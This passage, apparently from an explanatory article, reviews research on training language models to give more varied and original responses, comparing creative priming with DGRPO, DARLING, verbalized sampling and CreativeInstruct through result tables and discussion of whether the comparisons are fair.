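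Deviation has a stronger effect as part of the reward than as a weight, which is how DDPO uses it, because training can then discourage a good response. With the qualities and distances used earlier for the four programming jokes, the dark-mode joke's reward is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23. This is below the group's average of 0.26, so DGRPO makes the joke less likely despite its high quality.

Albalak and colleagues trained all three methods with and without a reward for departure. They generated 64 responses to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts, with a separate primer for every primed response. A response counted as new if its distance from the nearest of 64 answers from the untrained model was at least 0.2. It counted as good if a language-model judge scored it at or above the untrained model's average for that prompt. The NoveltyBench classifier grouped the responses that passed both tests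 into clusters, and the last column shows how many there were.

| Method | Departure rewarded | Quality, out of 100 | Distance to nearest untrained answer | Clusters, all responses | Clusters, new and good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming, untrained | – | 91.7 | 0.13 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | No | 87.5 | 0.14 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | No | 93.6 | 0.10 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Priming | No | 88.2 | 0.21 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
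| DGRPO | Yes | 77.3 | 0.26 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | Yes | 88.4 | 0.25 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Priming | Yes | 85.7 | 0.25 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Without a reward for departure, DGRPO produced almost as many clusters as priming, but far fewer of them contained responses that were both new and good. Variety within a group therefore didn't guarantee originality. Adding the reward to DARLING raised its count of clusters with responses that were both new and good from 1.8 to 16.4.

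The quality threshold penalizes DGRPO, because DGRPO with departure averaged only 77.3 for quality, compared with 90.5 for the untrained model. When Albalak and colleagues combined the results over all possible thresholds, priming still led both DGRPO and DARLING. Its lead over DGRPO fell from a factor of 3.0 to 1.5, while its lead over DARLING rose from 1.4 to 1.6.

### Is the comparison fair?

The model that scored 22.8 was trained on departure and quality, two of the things being counted. The two directly trained models had the same advantage, but the versions trained without a reward for departure give a harder test. Among those versions, priming scored 16.1, compared with 6.0 for DGRPO and 1.8 for DARLING, and roughly equalled DARLING trained with that reward.

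Even this version of priming gave some encouragement to depart from common answers, because the language model that rated primers was instructed to reserve the top scores on one criterion for advice such as listing the most common answers and questioning the assumption they share. When Albalak and colleagues tried a rubric that only subtracts points for faults, the count without a reward for departure fell from 16.1 to 10.4, still higher than with either direct method. With departure rewarded, changing the rubric made little difference.

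Priming also varies the input. Each of its 64 responses follows different guidance, while the direct methods receive the same prompt 64 times. Even primers written by the untrained Qwen model raised the average distance between responses from 0.12 to 0.21, with no loss of quality. However, priming requires generating a primer as well as an answer.

One result counts against a strong form of the paradox. Albalak and colleagues used the DGRPO and DARLING models to write primers for the untrained Qwen model, a task neither model had been trained for. They measured the new and good responses with the Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate how many effectively different responses a set contains. The score was 2.8 with DGRPO's primers, 3.2 with DARLING's, and 1.5 with an untrained primer. Direct training apparently taught these models something more general than which responses to repeat.

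The distances may partly reflect style. The table describes the versions trained with departure.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Responses with a list | Shift in use of function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 8B | 261 | 43% | – |
| DGRPO | 23 | 0.5% | 0.087 |
| DARLING | 410 | 86% | 0.138 |
| Priming | 141 | 8% | 0.045 |

Priming only slightly changed the use of function words such as "the" and "of", which depend little on a text's subject. Albalak and colleagues take this as evidence that priming mainly changes content. That seems plausible, but the primed responses were also much shorter and rarely contained lists, and an encoder could pick up both changes.

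The quality ratings are weaker evidence. Surprise is one of the judge's six general criteria, so being unusual can raise a response's score on both tests. The judge also gave 91 out of 100 to a primed dad joke about someone who tries to paint a wall with a brush and paints only their own face.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In this study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and automated judges agreed only weakly with their ratings. The scientists preferred ideas resembling their own, so they may have undervalued some original ones. Generating research ideas is also a different task from writing short creative answers.

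### Would more samples help?

During training, priming generates 64 responses per prompt, while the direct methods normally generate eight. Albalak and colleagues therefore used larger groups of responses to train DGRPO with a reward for departure.

| Group size | Quality | Distance to nearest untrained answer | Average distance between responses | Clusters, new and good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
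| 8 | 77.3 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 74.7 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 81.5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 69.1 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 9.7 |

DGRPO never reached the 22.8 achieved with priming. As the groups grew, its responses moved further from the untrained model's answers but closer to each other. This fits the paradox's prediction for a frozen reference set, because repeating a new answer doesn't reduce its reward for differing from that set.

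The evidence for a general limit is weaker. The count nearly doubles when the group size rises from 16 to 32, then falls sharply. Each size was apparently run only once, so chance could explain part of this pattern. The test also didn't include DARLING, which had more than twice DGRPO's count at the normal group size.

By contrast, when DARLING was trained with a reward for departure, its count of new and good clusters rose from 1.2 after two passes through the training data to 14.7 after six, dipped to 13.3 after eight, and reached 16.4 after ten. There was no clear sign that continued training made the model less creative by this measure. DARLING needed a much longer run to reach its result than Priming and DGRPO, which trained for only two passes.

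Albalak and colleagues also tried to restore DGRPO's quality by raising the quality term to powers of up to 2, but quality stayed between 76.5 and 80.1. This may be because the logistic function gives a response with a reward-model score of 0 a value of σ(5), or 0.993, which falls only to 0.987 when squared. If most responses scored well above −5, the exponent would hardly have changed their rewards. Moving the centre of the logistic function would be a stronger test.

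### Priming commercial models

A primer is ordinary text, so it can also guide a model whose weights are unavailable. Albalak and colleagues used the priming model trained with Qwen3 8B to guide four commercial models. They also tested verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method of asking a model for several responses with stated probabilities. The table shows the number of clusters in 64 responses.

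| Response model | Direct request | Priming | Verbalized sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 23.9 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 18.4 | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 32.3 | 24.8 | 45.5 |

Priming produced about 4.5 to 10 times as many clusters as a direct request, with equal or better quality ratings. But verbalized sampling, which needs no training, produced more clusters than priming on two of the four models. Priming's advantage is clearer among responses that are both new and good. It produced 10 to 22 clusters of these, compared with 6 to 10 for verbalized sampling, and combining the methods produced 26 to 33.

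Albalak and colleagues compared each commercial model with its own direct answers, so we can't tell from these counts which model is most creative. They also didn't test an untrained priming model with the four models. A commercial model might write useful primers for itself, which would leave less for the specially trained priming model to add.

Guidance also has limits, since a response model can ignore it. One primer asked for a dad joke without clichés, and Qwen answered with the old joke about a scarecrow outstanding in his field. Nautilus' *Can "Beginner's Mind" Help AI with Creativity?* describes another preprint from Lila Sciences, the company behind creative priming, in which models deprived of knowledge about a subject produced more original ideas than a model told to pretend it had forgotten. One suggested cleaning teeth with a stone pushed around by the tongue. These models failed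 in more complex fields, so removing knowledge isn't a general substitute for good guidance.

### Variety without a diversity reward

Training examples can also make responses more varied without any diversity score. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, teach an instruction-tuned model when to write more like a base model. They prepare the examples as follows:

1. Two models, a base model and its instruction-tuned version, write one response together. A program chooses between them at each token.
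2. The tuned model supplies punctuation and words where the choice is fairly certain. The base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible.
3. The program places markers at the start and end of the passages from the base model.
4. The tuned model learns to reproduce the whole response, including the markers.

After training, the model writes the markers itself, so it no longer needs the base model. Sahu and colleagues used 4,000 writing prompts with three responses each.

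Imitation can preserve variety because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If half the examples set a story in a forest and half in a village, a model that imitates them perfectly will use each setting half the time. But the new variety comes from the base model, so this method is better suited to recovering lost answers than to finding answers that neither model would give.

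The table shows results on story writing with Llama 3.1 8B. To measure structural difference, a language model represents each story as a network of characters and events, then estimates how much editing it would take to turn one network into another. A language model also rates relevance, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores writing quality.

| Model | Embedding distance | Structural difference | Relevance, out of 5 | Writing quality, out of 10 |
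|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.37 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| Both models, choosing token by token | 0.26 | 0.37 | 3.41 | 5.73 |
| CrPO | 0.35 | 0.51 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| Same examples without markers | 0.44 | 0.52 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.46 | 0.55 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

CreativeInstruct was more varied than the pair of models that wrote its training examples. But most of the gain appeared without the markers, so teaching a model when to switch explains only a small part of it here. The markers improved writing quality more than variety. On Qwen3 32B, the version without markers had the larger embedding distance, though CreativeInstruct's stories differed more in structure. Relevance fell in all five models that Sahu and colleagues tested, which suggests that some of the variety came from straying from the prompt.

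Sahu and colleagues also asked three students with technical backgrounds to compare CreativeInstruct with the original Llama model. For each of 50 prompts, a student saw five short stories from each model, without knowing which model wrote which. The students preferred CreativeInstruct for creativity in 70.3% of comparisons, a statistically significant difference. They preferred it for diversity in only 57.4%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. The students agreed with each other about quality less often than chance would predict, so the researchers left out those ratings. The study therefore can't show whether readers noticed any loss of quality.

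One prompt asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday. Four of the original model's five stories began with the narrator waking to "an eerie silence", compared with one of CreativeInstruct's five. All ten stories were told in the first person.
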